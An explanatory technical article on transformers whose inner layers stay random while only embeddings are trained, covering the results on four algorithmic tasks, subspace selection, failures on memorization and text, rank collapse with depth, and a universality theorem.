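# What frozen random transformers can compute when only their embeddings are trained

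## The experiment and its results on four algorithmic tasks

A random transformer is a neural network of the kind behind today's language models, but its inner layers keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the vectors at the network's input and output. Zhong and Andreas named these networks in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. They found that random transformers can learn two kinds of addition, a lookup task and the checking of parentheses with perfect accuracy, although about 97 percent or more of their parameters never change. The networks did poorly at memorizing arbitrary facts and at modeling text. The findings are relevant to where trained networks get their abilities and to what researchers can infer from studying a network's inner workings.

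### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or any other symbols from a fixed list. The embedding turns tokens into numbers using a table with one vector for each token and one for each position in the sequence. The network adds the token's vector to the position's vector, so a 7 in first place and a 7 in fifth place start out as different vectors. The number of coordinates in each vector, called the network's width, is the same in every layer.

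The intermediate layers then revise the vectors, each in two steps. The first is attention, whose basic action, in the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of it, is to move information from one token to another. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *t* with the keys at *t* and at all earlier positions, and the comparison fixes how much of each position's value flows to *t*:

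$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The second step is a feed-forward layer. At each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both steps add their result to the existing vector. After the last layer, a single matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for each possible output token.

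A transformer combines information from different tokens only through attention. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no intermediate layers, in which the embedding feeds straight into the unembedding, and note that it can predict the next token only from the present one. Neither the embedding nor the unembedding can add two numbers by itself, however well it is trained, so the layers between them have to combine the tokens.

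Researchers who study the inside of trained networks describe what they find as circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, or the features they represent, and its edges are the flow of information between them. More loosely, a circuit is a part of the computation that carries out an identifiable procedure. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what followed it. This takes two heads in successive layers, and the first prepares the information that the second uses.

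### Embedding-only training

Circuits of this kind often appear in trained transformers, and Zhong and Andreas compare two explanations. The first is that the architecture makes algorithms easy to learn. An untrained transformer would then do nothing useful, but the shape of its loss landscape would let gradient descent find the algorithm with little data and computation. The second is that the algorithms are already implemented in some form at initialization, because of the architecture and the way the random parameters are drawn.

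Their test is to freeze the intermediate layers and see what training can still achieve. Write *E* for the embedding (tokens and positions together), *F* for the parameters of the intermediate layers and *U* for the unembedding. The two procedures are then

$$\text{full training:}\quad \min_{E,\,F,\,U}\ \sum_{x,\,n} -\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1\ldots n};\,E,F,U)$$

$$\text{embedding-only training:}\quad \min_{E,\,U}\ \sum_{x,\,n} -\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1\ldots n};\,E,F,U)$$

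Both kinds of training minimize the same loss, which is large when the network gives the correct next token a low probability. They differ only in whether they update *F*. Zhong and Andreas argue that if embedding-only training succeeds, the random layers must already compute the wanted function on some set of internal vectors, and training only had to find a way to encode the inputs and decode the outputs.

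Training the embeddings can change the attention pattern of a frozen layer. The matrices that produce queries and keys stay fixed, but the queries and keys also depend on the layer's input vectors, which training controls through the embeddings. A random head can therefore link one token with another if the two tokens' embeddings take suitable values.

The frozen parameters use the standard initialization for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. This initialization does not favor arithmetic or recall. Most weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The feed-forward weights have a smaller standard deviation of $0.02/\sqrt{2m}$, where *m* is the number of layers, or 0.01 for the two-layer networks in the main experiments. Biases start at zero.

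At width 1,024 the two intermediate layers hold 25,194,496 parameters. What training can reach depends on the vocabulary and on the length of the sequence:

| Task | Trained parameters | Frozen parameters | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 203,776 | 25,194,496 | 0.8% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 626,688 | 25,194,496 | 2.4% |
| Decimal addition | 104,448 | 25,194,496 | 0.4% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 90,112 | 25,194,496 | 0.4% |

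The published count for modular addition looks like a mistake. It corresponds to a vocabulary of 97 tokens, but addition modulo 199 needs at least 199, which would make the trained share about 1.6 percent. Either way, the trained part is small compared with the frozen part, but its couple of hundred thousand adjustable numbers could still store many answers outright. Accuracy on questions the network has not seen is therefore the main evidence that it does more than memorize.

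### The four tasks

In modular addition, the input is two whole numbers from 0 to 198, and the output is the remainder when their sum is divided by 199. For 150 and 100, the right answer is 51. Zhong and Andreas used 95 percent of the 39,601 ordered pairs for training and kept the rest, close to 2,000, for testing. Most test pairs also appear in the training set in reverse order, so a network could answer them by memorizing pairs and ignoring their order. A network that did only this would get about 95 percent of the test pairs right, because about one in twenty does not appear in the training set in reverse order.

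Needle-in-a-haystack tests recall within the input. The network receives up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and has to produce the value that was paired with it. For the input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, the answer is 2. The encoding uses different tokens for the final b and the earlier b, so the network also has to learn, through the embedding, that the two belong together.

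In the decimal addition task, the network adds two ten-digit numbers. Each digit is one token, and the digits of both numbers and their sum are written in reverse order. With two-digit numbers, for example, 39 + 71 = 110 becomes the input 9 3 1 7 and the output 0 1 1. Reversing the digits makes the task easier because the units come first, so the network can compute each carry before it reaches the digit that depends on it.

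The last task is to decide whether a string of at most 60 parentheses is balanced, which means it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. For example, (())() is balanced and )( is not. Random strings are almost always unbalanced, often obviously, so Zhong and Andreas generated two thirds of the strings as balanced ones and then corrupted many of the strings by swapping or flipping a few parentheses. The vocabulary has only four tokens, so the token embedding and the unembedding together have 8,192 parameters, and most of the trained parameters are in the positional embeddings.

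For the last three tasks, the training program generated a new batch of 1,000 examples at each of 10,000 steps. It measured accuracy on a fixed test set.

### Accuracy

The table shows the median test accuracy of ten runs with different random initializations. "Trained" means that training could adjust all parameters. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. It was also fully trained.

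| Network | Modular addition | Needle-in-a-haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, width 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, width 16 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 87.3% |
| Trained, width 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Trained, width 16 | 97.2% | 12.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| LSTM, width 1,024 | 100% | 99.5% | 53.0% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas report that the wide random transformers reached perfect accuracy consistently across restarts, which a median alone would not show. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) independently replicated the result on one task, ten-digit addition, in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* Their two-layer random transformer scored 100 percent, but with eight layers the score fell to 23.5 percent.

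The fully trained transformer of width 1,024 gets only 92.3 percent on parentheses, less than its random counterpart. The problem lies in optimization rather than capacity, because full training could always leave the intermediate layers unchanged and adjust only the embeddings, so every solution open to the random transformer is also open to the trained one. Zhong and Andreas attribute the lower score to imperfect hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and it does not show an advantage of freezing.

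Width matters far more. With 16 coordinates, the random transformer reaches only 1.3 percent accuracy on modular addition, while a fully trained network of the same width reaches 97.2 percent. Sixteen coordinates are therefore enough for the computation only when the layers are trained too. Even the fully trained narrow network fails on recall, so recall is not a useful test of freezing at this width. Narrowing the network from 1,024 to 16 also removes 63 of every 64 trained parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Still, the pattern fits Zhong and Andreas's explanation that embedding-only training picks out a few useful directions from the many that a wide random layer offers.

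The random transformer outperforms the LSTM, a fully trained recurrent network, but mostly because of ten-digit addition, the only one of the four tasks on which the LSTM falls clearly behind.

To check that the tasks were hard enough for the results to be interesting, Zhong and Andreas replaced the attention weights with a plain prefix sum, in which each position receives the sum of everything up to and including itself, whatever the tokens are. A two-layer network of this kind, with width 512, scored 17.7 percent on needle-in-a-haystack, 26.4 percent on decimal addition and 97.3 percent on parentheses. They take the gaps as confirmation that the tasks are difficult. This is right for needle-in-a-haystack. A network that simply repeated some value from its input would be correct about 14 percent of the time, given how the number of pairs varies, and the prefix sum does little better. It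 is hardly right for parentheses, because the running count of opening minus closing parentheses is itself a prefix sum.

The result on decimal addition is harder to interpret than the baseline suggests. Dong and colleagues built a network called MixiT, in which attention mixes positions in a fixed random way regardless of the input, while the embeddings and feed-forward layers learn as usual. It reached 100 percent on ten-digit addition and 96.2 percent on their version of the parenthesis task, but 11.2 percent on recall. Addition therefore does not require attention that depends on the tokens. The prefix sum probably fails on addition because it weights all earlier positions equally, which makes the digits hard to tell apart, whereas a random mixture gives them different weights. Recall is the task that most plainly requires frozen attention to depend on the input's content, so the perfect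 score there is the most informative of the four.

### Training only some of the embeddings

Embedding-only training adjusts the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the unembedding. Zhong and Andreas repeated the experiment at width 1,024 with some of these frozen as well.

| What is trained | Modular addition, training pairs | Modular addition, test pairs | Needle-in-a-haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
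|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9% | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Embedding only (tokens and positions) | 68.3% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Everything except positions | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |

In the modular addition task, when only the unembedding is trained, each pair of numbers produces a fixed vector of 1,024 coordinates, and the unembedding acts as a linear classifier on those vectors. It gets 47.9 percent of the training pairs right but only 0.4 percent of the test pairs, about the same as the 0.5 percent expected from guessing among 199 answers. The classifier has memorized about half the answers it was shown and learned nothing about addition. The random layers, given random embeddings, therefore pass on enough information to tell many pairs apart, but not in a form from which a linear classifier can recover the sum. The information takes that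 form only when the token embeddings are trained too, and accuracy on the test pairs then rises to 100 percent.

With a trained embedding and a random unembedding, the network fails on modular addition in much the same way, scoring 68.3 percent on training pairs and 1.2 percent on test pairs. It performs the other three tasks perfectly. Zhong and Andreas conclude that all three tables must be trained for a network to complete all the tasks reliably. This is correct for the four tasks together, but only modular addition shows the need for a trained unembedding. Trained positions matter mainly for decimal addition, where the network has to line up the corresponding digits of the two numbers; without them accuracy drops to 48.5 percent. Across the four tasks, the input embedding seems to matter most.

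### Earlier work with random networks

Training only the unembedding is a form of reservoir computing, and its failure on every task here distinguishes the new result from that older method. In reservoir computing, a large random recurrent network transforms the input and only a simple readout is trained. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) traces it as a unified framework to Jaeger's 2001 report on echo state networks and to work by Maass and colleagues in 2002. Other earlier work used random convolutional networks to extract visual features, found subnetworks inside untrained networks that perform well once the other connections are pruned (a strong form of the "lottery ticket" hypothesis), or repurposed a trained network by learning a new input transformation, called neural reprogramming. Embedding-only training resembles reprogramming most closely, except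 that the network being reprogrammed has never been trained.

*Reservoir Transformers* (2020) had already combined frozen random layers with trained layers in a transformer. *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (2021), by Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, is a closer forerunner, though Zhong and Andreas do not cite it. Lu and colleagues mainly studied a GPT-2 that was pretrained on text and then frozen while new input and output layers were trained on other tasks. As a control, they ran the same procedure on a randomly initialized 12-layer network. They also trained its positional embeddings and the scale and shift parameters of its normalization layers, so a few parameters inside the mostly frozen body changed, whereas Zhong and Andreas keep that body entirely fixed.

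The random network computed the bitwise exclusive-or of two five-bit strings with 100 percent accuracy. On a memory task, it had to restore a string it had seen earlier after about half the bits were masked. It scored 75.8 percent, close to the 75 percent expected from copying the visible bits and guessing the rest. The text-trained network scored 100 percent on both tasks, while a frozen random LSTM stayed at about 50 percent on both. In 2021, the evidence for algorithms in a random transformer was therefore limited to a short exclusive-or. Zhong and Andreas extended it to recall among 30 pairs and carrying across ten digits.

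## Low-dimensional subspaces and the limits they set

Zhong and Andreas attribute these successes to subspace selection. In their account, embedding-only training steers the network's internal vectors into a few directions where the frozen layers already compute the desired function. If they are right, a random transformer should fail when a task needs many directions at once. They tested this prediction on memorization, language modeling and imitating other networks.

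### How training selects a subspace

A frozen layer can take any 1,024-dimensional vector as input, but in a given task it receives only vectors computed from the embeddings. Training determines those vectors. The layer's behavior on all other vectors never affects the output, so it can remain random.

A single attention head shows how much choice a wide layer leaves. Suppose training places every token's vector in a subspace of *r* dimensions. Each vector is then $Pa$, where the 1,024 × *r* matrix $P$ fixes the subspace and the *r* numbers in $a$ fix the token's place in it. Leaving out normalization and a constant factor, the score that decides how strongly a token with coordinates $a$ attends to one with coordinates $b$ is

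$$(W_Q P a)^\top (W_K P b) = a^\top \left(P^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\right) b$$

The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are frozen, but on this subspace only the *r* × *r* matrix in brackets matters, and training can change it through $P$. When *r* = 2, that matrix has four entries, while $P$ has 2,048 in a network of width 1,024 and 32 in a network of width 16. This comparison only counts unknowns, and it greatly understates what training must do, because the same subspace also has to suit every other head and the feed-forward layers. A narrow network therefore runs out of free parameters much sooner than a wide one.

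### Measuring the concentration

To see whether random transformers use few directions after training, Zhong and Andreas ran randomly chosen inputs through them and collected the vectors after the embedding and after each layer. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along the *i*-th direction and $s_i$ for the variance of the *i*-th most variable single coordinate. They compared

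$$\frac{\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_{10}}{\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_{1024}}\ \text{(principal components)}\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{s_1+\cdots+s_{10}}{s_1+\cdots+s_{1024}}\ \text{(neurons)}$$

"Neurons" here means the coordinates of the internal vectors. If the network worked through a sparse subnetwork, as in the lottery-ticket hypothesis, both shares would be high. If it works in a subspace whose directions each combine many neurons, only the principal components' share is high. In the extreme case, where all the vectors lie on one line along which every coordinate varies equally, one principal component explains all the variance, while ten neurons explain about 1 percent.

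The table gives median shares for networks of width 1,024. The last column is the highest neuron share at any of the three points.

| Task | Network | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Ten neurons, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Random | 72.9% | 63.6% | 44.7% | 3.3% |
| | Trained | 42.0% | 21.5% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | Random | 31.3% | 30.0% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
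| | Trained | 35.5% | 83.5% | 47.7% | 5.2% |
| Decimal addition | Random | 55.1% | 72.7% | 63.5% | 3.9% |
| | Trained | 45.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 3.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | Random | 74.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 4.9% |
| | Trained | 72.0% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 18.0% |

In the random transformers, ten neurons explain at most 4.9 percent of the variance, whereas ten principal components explain between 21.5 and 85.8 percent. The networks' computation is spread over many neurons, and a sparse subnetwork describes it poorly, at least for the vectors that pass between layers. Zhong and Andreas did not measure the units inside the feed-forward layers.

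It is less clear that random transformers use unusually few directions. They do on modular addition, but on the other tasks the fully trained network's variance is more concentrated after both layers. This is especially true on needle-in-a-haystack, where ten directions hold 83.5 percent of the variance after layer 1 in the fully trained network and 30.0 percent in the random transformer. These tasks seem to produce low-dimensional vectors whether training changes the whole network or only the embeddings. Some of the concentration is also unavoidable. Decimal addition has 31 tokens and 40 positions, so the embedding vectors span at most 71 directions, and the top ten must hold at least 14 percent of the variance regardless of training. Zhong and Andreas give no figures for the same networks before training, so it is unclear how much of the concentration training adds.

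Explained variance is also only correlational. It measures where the vectors vary, but the network's computation may depend on other directions. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one simple and one complicated. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, but the simple property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the complicated one for about 5 percent.

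A direct test would measure accuracy after removing the subspace, and again after keeping only the subspace. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes such a test on fully trained one-layer transformers of width 64 that predict a random process with four states. Removing a three-dimensional subspace reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only that subspace preserved the original accuracy. Zhong and Andreas report no such experiment on random transformers.

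Even a removal test can mislead if it measures only accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a small feed-forward network on modular addition and then deleted the weaker directions of its first weight matrix. At one point in training, 65 of the 128 directions were enough to preserve test accuracy, but the network needed about 122 to keep its outputs within 10 percent of their original values. In a fully trained one-layer transformer, 8 to 13 directions per weight matrix were enough to keep the outputs within that range. A transformer can therefore depend on few directions when it does modular addition, but this evidence comes from networks whose layers were trained.

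### Why a few dimensions can be enough

Zhong and Andreas also argue theoretically that narrow intermediate layers are enough for their tasks. They define a task's intermediate complexity as the smallest width at which the intermediate layers can perform it, and they bound this width by designing a two-layer transformer for each task.

Let $x_i$ be the running balance of parentheses after *i* symbols, where each opening one counts as +1 and each closing one as −1. A balanced string ends at zero and never goes below it. In the first layer, a head that attends equally to all positions so far computes the average, $x_i/i$, which can replace $x_i$ because it has the same sign. In the second layer, the last position attends to the position where $x_i/i$ is smallest. The network then checks whether that position is the last one and whether its value is zero.

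| String | Running balance | Divided by position | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1/3, 0 | Position 3 | Unbalanced |
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1/3, 0 | Position 4, the last | Balanced |

The string)( has two parentheses of each kind and ends at balance zero, so a network that only compared the totals would accept it. The design rejects it because the balance drops to −1 at the third symbol, which draws the last position's attention there. Ties need some care. In() the value zero occurs at positions 2 and 4, and the last position has to choose itself. The design therefore gives later positions a small bonus, with attention scores of

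$$T\left(-\frac{x_i}{i} + \varepsilon i\right)$$

where a large *T* makes attention settle almost entirely on one position and *ε* is too small to outweigh a real difference. Each position has to hold only its symbol, its average, a few numbers that mark its place and whatever it retrieves. A handful of dimensions is enough for strings of any length.

Six dimensions are enough for modular addition. The numbers sit around a circle, which takes two coordinates, and the network averages the two inputs' vectors, so the direction of the average depends on the sum. The vectors of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle almost cancel, so Zhong and Andreas add two more circles to cover those cases. For decimal addition, the network adds the two numbers up to the current digit, scaled so that this digit is in the ones place, and subtracts what it has already written. At the tens digit of 39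 + 71 this gives 3.9 + 7.1 − 0.0 = 11, so the digit to write is 1. The result is always a whole number from 0 to 19, and the number of dimensions does not grow with the length of the numbers.

For recall, Zhong and Andreas allow one dimension for each symbol in the vocabulary. Each position has to store two symbols, its own and the preceding one, so their bound is twice the vocabulary size. With 256 tokens, that is 512 dimensions, half of the network's 1,024. The bound is loose, because Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a two-layer transformer can perform this kind of recall with a number of dimensions that does not depend on the vocabulary size. Random transformers may not learn such a compact solution. Their vectors are least concentrated in the needle-in-a-haystack task, which they still perform perfectly.

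All these designs rely on choosing every weight freely. They show that a low-dimensional circuit for the task exists, but a random transformer might not contain a similar one.

### Tasks that need more room

In the memorization task, Zhong and Andreas assigned a random nine-bit answer, from 0 to 511, to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained two-layer networks of width 128 to reproduce the answers. No rule connects the pairs to their answers, so the frozen layers contain no useful function and the trained vectors must store the answers.

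| Network | Accuracy | Trained parameters | Bits stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.5% | 659,584 | 1,900,177 | 2.88 |
| Random | 4.5% | 262,784 | 106,876 | 0.41 |

The random transformer had 40 percent as many parameters to train as the fully trained network but stored less than 6 percent as many bits, so the difference in parameters explains only part of the gap. Zhong and Andreas argue that, on memorization and text, random transformers concentrated their vectors in fewer directions than trained networks did and performed worse as a result. Their measurements give little support for this on memorization. At the embedding, ten directions held 27.5 percent of the variance in the random transformer and 15.0 percent in the trained network. But after the first and second layers, they held 27.5 and 24.7 percent in the random transformer, close to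 the 25.3 and 23.4 percent in the trained network. On modular addition, the random transformer's vectors were far more concentrated than the trained network's, yet it lost no accuracy.

The missing capacity may lie in the feed-forward weights instead. Dong and colleagues froze only the feed-forward layers and ran the same memorization task. The network stored 1.13 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.98 with full training.

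For text, Zhong and Andreas used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trained parameters, reached a loss of 2.64. A fully trained network of width 32, with 0.7 million parameters, did about as well, and the best fully trained networks reached 1.35. A loss of 2.64 is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 1.35 to choosing among about four. The random transformer's stories are largely grammatical and keep to their main character, but they include sentences such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower."

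In language modeling, the concentration of variance fits the explanation better. In four-layer networks, ten directions held 30 to 32 percent of the variance after every layer of the random transformer, while in the trained network their share fell from 27.3 percent to 17.6 percent from the first layer to the last. But the causation could run the other way. The random transformer's variance may be more concentrated because it has learned less about language and so has less to represent.

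Circuit imitation is the closest to a controlled test, because Zhong and Andreas set the size of the target computation themselves. They generated small random transformers with three layers and widths from 4 to 128, then trained only the embeddings of a separate random transformer to reproduce each small network's output probabilities on random sequences of 40 tokens. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32, and fully trained transformers did much better. This agrees loosely with the TinyStories result, where a frozen transformer with 512 hidden dimensions performed about as well as a fully trained one with about 32.

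The targets' outputs were about equally unpredictable at every width, but how much they changed from one input to another varied about fourfold. A target whose output changes more with its input is probably harder to imitate, so width may not account for the whole rise in error.

### Depth and rank collapse

Adding layers doesn't give a random transformer more capacity. On TinyStories, two-layer random transformers reached a lower loss than four-layer ones. On ten-digit addition, Dong and colleagues found perfect accuracy with two layers and a steep drop with eight. Sixteen layers did no better, at 22.9 percent. Full training can make an unneeded layer nearly harmless, but in a random transformer every added layer alters the vectors in a random way, and training the embeddings cannot switch it off.

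Dong and colleagues blame rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens grow more alike with each layer. This happens because small random weights at initialization give attention scores close to zero, so the softmax produces nearly equal weights and each position receives roughly the average of all the vectors up to and including its own. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculate that in very long sequences, attention returns the same vector for every token if the query and key weights are below a critical size. Only the skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, then keep the tokens distinct. In networks where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the collapse appears among the later tokens, where the network outputs the answer to an addition.

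Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, tested the role of averaging by subtracting the plain average from the attention weights of an untrained network, which suppressed the growth in similarity. They also showed that similarity grows more slowly in networks that normalize vectors before each step rather than after it, as the networks of Dong and colleagues do. These results describe networks before training. They apply only in part to a random transformer with trained embeddings, because training can choose embeddings that make a frozen head more selective.

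As evidence, Dong and colleagues measured the covariance between the last-layer vectors of different tokens in the same sequence, which is higher when the vectors are more alike. They compared the random transformer with MixiT, a network with fixed random mixing that they designed to prevent collapse.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | 0.00218 | 0.01450 | 0.02075 | 0.01946 | 0.05438 |
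| MixiT | 0.00088 | 0.00260 | 0.00210 | 0.00154 | 0.00104 |

The random transformer's covariance rises almost tenfold between two and eight layers, and its addition fails in the same range. MixiT still adds perfectly at sixteen layers. Rank collapse is therefore a plausible cause of the failure, but the evidence is indirect because the covariances come from Wikipedia text rather than from addition. MixiT also trains its feed-forward layers, which may contribute as much to its success as its stable mixing does.

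Moderately deep random transformers can still perform well. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, trained only the embedding and unembedding of four-layer random networks with skip connections and normalization but no feed-forward layers. At width 2,280, these networks reached 89 to 93 percent accuracy on tasks that chain three or four retrievals. The paper's theory suggests another difficulty with depth, because the width proved sufficient for a random network to reproduce any smaller one grows as the number of heads raised to the power of the number of layers.

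The measurements do not fit Dong and colleagues' further claim that rank collapse explains subspace selection. Rank collapse happens in the frozen layers, but the concentration is already 72.9 percent for modular addition, 74.9 percent for parentheses and 43.0 percent for text at the embedding, before any frozen layer has acted. If the layers produced the concentration, it should grow with depth. Instead, it shrinks from each stage to the next on modular addition and needle-in-a-haystack, and on the other two algorithmic tasks it rises in the first layer and falls in the second. Rank collapse also erases the differences between tokens, which a network needs to add or recall anything. At most, rank collapse could influence which subspace training selects, since only differences that survive the averaging can reach the unembedding.

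## Whether the circuits are present before training

Because embedding-only training never changes the intermediate layers, Zhong and Andreas infer that the untrained layers already implement the task, up to a choice of encoding. Suppose training ends with the embedding $E^*$ and the unembedding $U^*$. The frozen layers *F* then satisfy

$$U^*\big(F(E^*(x))\big) = f(x)$$

for the wanted function *f*, and they satisfied it from the moment of initialization, when nobody had yet found $E^*$ and $U^*$.

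The inference is valid, but what it shows depends on how many other functions the same layers could compute with other embeddings. If they could compute only a few, it makes sense to say that addition is in the layers. If they could compute very many, the embedding is more like a program and the layers are like the computer that runs it, so the layers' ability to compute addition doesn't mean they contained it before training.

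Zhong and Andreas find familiar structures in their networks. In the recall task, a first-layer head links each value to its marker, and a second-layer head links the final marker to the right value, much as an induction head would. In modular addition, training arranges the embeddings of the numbers in circles, as it does in fully trained networks. The frozen layers supply only the operation that combines two points on a circle.

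The consistency of Zhong and Andreas's results across ten random draws also favors the program reading. It is unlikely that every draw happened to contain a parenthesis checker and an adder. More likely, wide random layers can compute many functions, and the embedding determines which ones they compute.

### The embedding as a program

Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They call a fixed transformer universal for a class of target transformers if, for every target *T* in the class, there is an embedding matrix *E* with

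$$\mathrm{UT}(X, E) = T(X) \quad \text{for every input } X \text{ of every length}$$

Each row of *X* represents one token as $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers, where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the vocabulary size in the experiments. The equality is exact, and the unembedding stays fixed too, so everything specific to the target is in *E*. The name recalls Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other machine if its input includes a description of that machine.

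The basic proof concerns transformers made only of attention, with *H* heads in each of *L* layers. The output of such a network is a sum over all the ways to pick one head from each layer:

$$T(X) = \sum_{h_1,\ldots,h_L} A^{L,h_L}\cdots A^{1,h_1}\; X\; M^{1,h_1}\cdots M^{L,h_L}$$

The attention matrix $A^{l,h}$ determines how much each position takes from every other position. The matrix $M^{l,h}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices, transforms the content that the head moves. Two networks give the same output if they have the same attention matrices and the same product of the $M^{l,h}$ matrices along every sequence of heads.

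Both requirements turn into equations for *E*. Let $R_Q$, $R_K$ and $R_V$ be the frozen query, key and value matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the target's query and key matrices, and *U* the frozen unembedding. The queries agree if, for every sequence of earlier heads,

$$E\,R_V^{1,h_1}\cdots R_V^{t,h_t}\,R_Q^{t+1,h} = M^{1,h_1}\cdots M^{t,h_t}\,W_Q^{t+1,h}$$

and the same equation with $R_K$ and $W_K$ makes the keys agree. The attention matrices then match layer by layer, because each layer's queries and keys depend only on attention that already matches. For the content, every complete sequence of heads has to satisfy

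$$E\,R_V^{1,h_1}\cdots R_V^{L,h_L}\,U = M^{1,h_1}\cdots M^{L,h_L}$$

The only unknown is *E*, and all the equations are linear in it. They have a solution if the columns that multiply *E* are linearly independent, which requires a width at least equal to the number of columns. With head dimension *d* and more than one head, that number is

$$\frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d + H^L d_{\text{in}}$$

Random columns are independent with probability 1, because they can be dependent only if a certain polynomial in the weights is exactly zero. A random transformer of this width is therefore almost surely universal. For four heads, *d* = 24 and $d_{\text{in}}$ = 4, the count is:

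| | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Columns for queries and keys | 960 | 16,320 |
| Columns for sequences of heads | 64 | 1,024 |
| Sufficient width | 1,024 | 17,344 |

In the two-layer case, the embedding holds 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers, more than the target's 3,072 parameters, and is in effect a rewritten copy of the target. Liu and colleagues also built a universal transformer by hand, with frozen weights that are all zeros and ones. Its embedding stores products of the target's weight matrices in separate blocks of coordinates, and its layers mostly just select the right block at each step. Those layers contain nothing specific to any task. If "already implemented" means only that a suitable embedding exists, a universal network already implements every target in its class.

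### How far the theorem reaches

For deep networks the sufficient width is enormous. Twelve layers of twelve heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, allow almost nine trillion sequences of heads. Liu and colleagues prove that some exponential growth with depth is unavoidable for their method. Any fixed network that reproduces the target's attention matrices needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, even if the input has a single coordinate and the network is given the correct attention matrices. This bound is about three million for twelve layers of twelve heads, but only 4 for two layers of four heads, far below the sufficient width of 1,024. The bound does not apply to a network that produces the same outputs through different attention patterns, which might need less width.

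The theorem does not cover the networks tested in 2024. The width it proves sufficient is always at least 2*Hd*, but a GPT-2-style network has width exactly *Hd*. The recall task also has a 256-token vocabulary, so with two heads and two layers, the sequences of heads alone would take up all 1,024 coordinates.

The proof also fails for two components of the 2024 networks. Layer normalization rescales each vector by its own mean and variance, which change when the embedding moves the vector into a wider space. An ordinary feed-forward layer passes everything through a nonlinear function, which leaves no linear path for the target's weights. Liu and colleagues can extend the theorem to skip connections and to gated feed-forward layers, in which a linear branch multiplies a nonlinear one, but the gated layers greatly increase the sufficient width. In the two-layer example, a target with just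 16 feed-forward units per layer raises it from 1,024 to 90,304.

Even a solution that exists with probability 1 may also be very sensitive to rounding, and for random weights the theorem gives no uniform guarantee at finite precision. So the theorem makes the program reading precise and shows that it can be true of random layers, but it does not explain why the 2024 networks succeeded.

### What training can find

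Even if a suitable embedding exists, gradient descent may not find it. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does by training only the embeddings. One of their tasks, 2-hop recall, chains two retrievals. In the sequence a a b c c a b c a, the last token is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the previous b is followed by c, so the answer is c. Guessing gives 20 percent accuracy. All the networks below have width 1,024, which meets the theorem's condition for this task.

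| Network on 2-hop recall | Hand-built, frozen | Random, frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 33.2% | 30.5% | 51.8% |
| With skip connections | 53.8% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| With skip connections and layer normalization | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |

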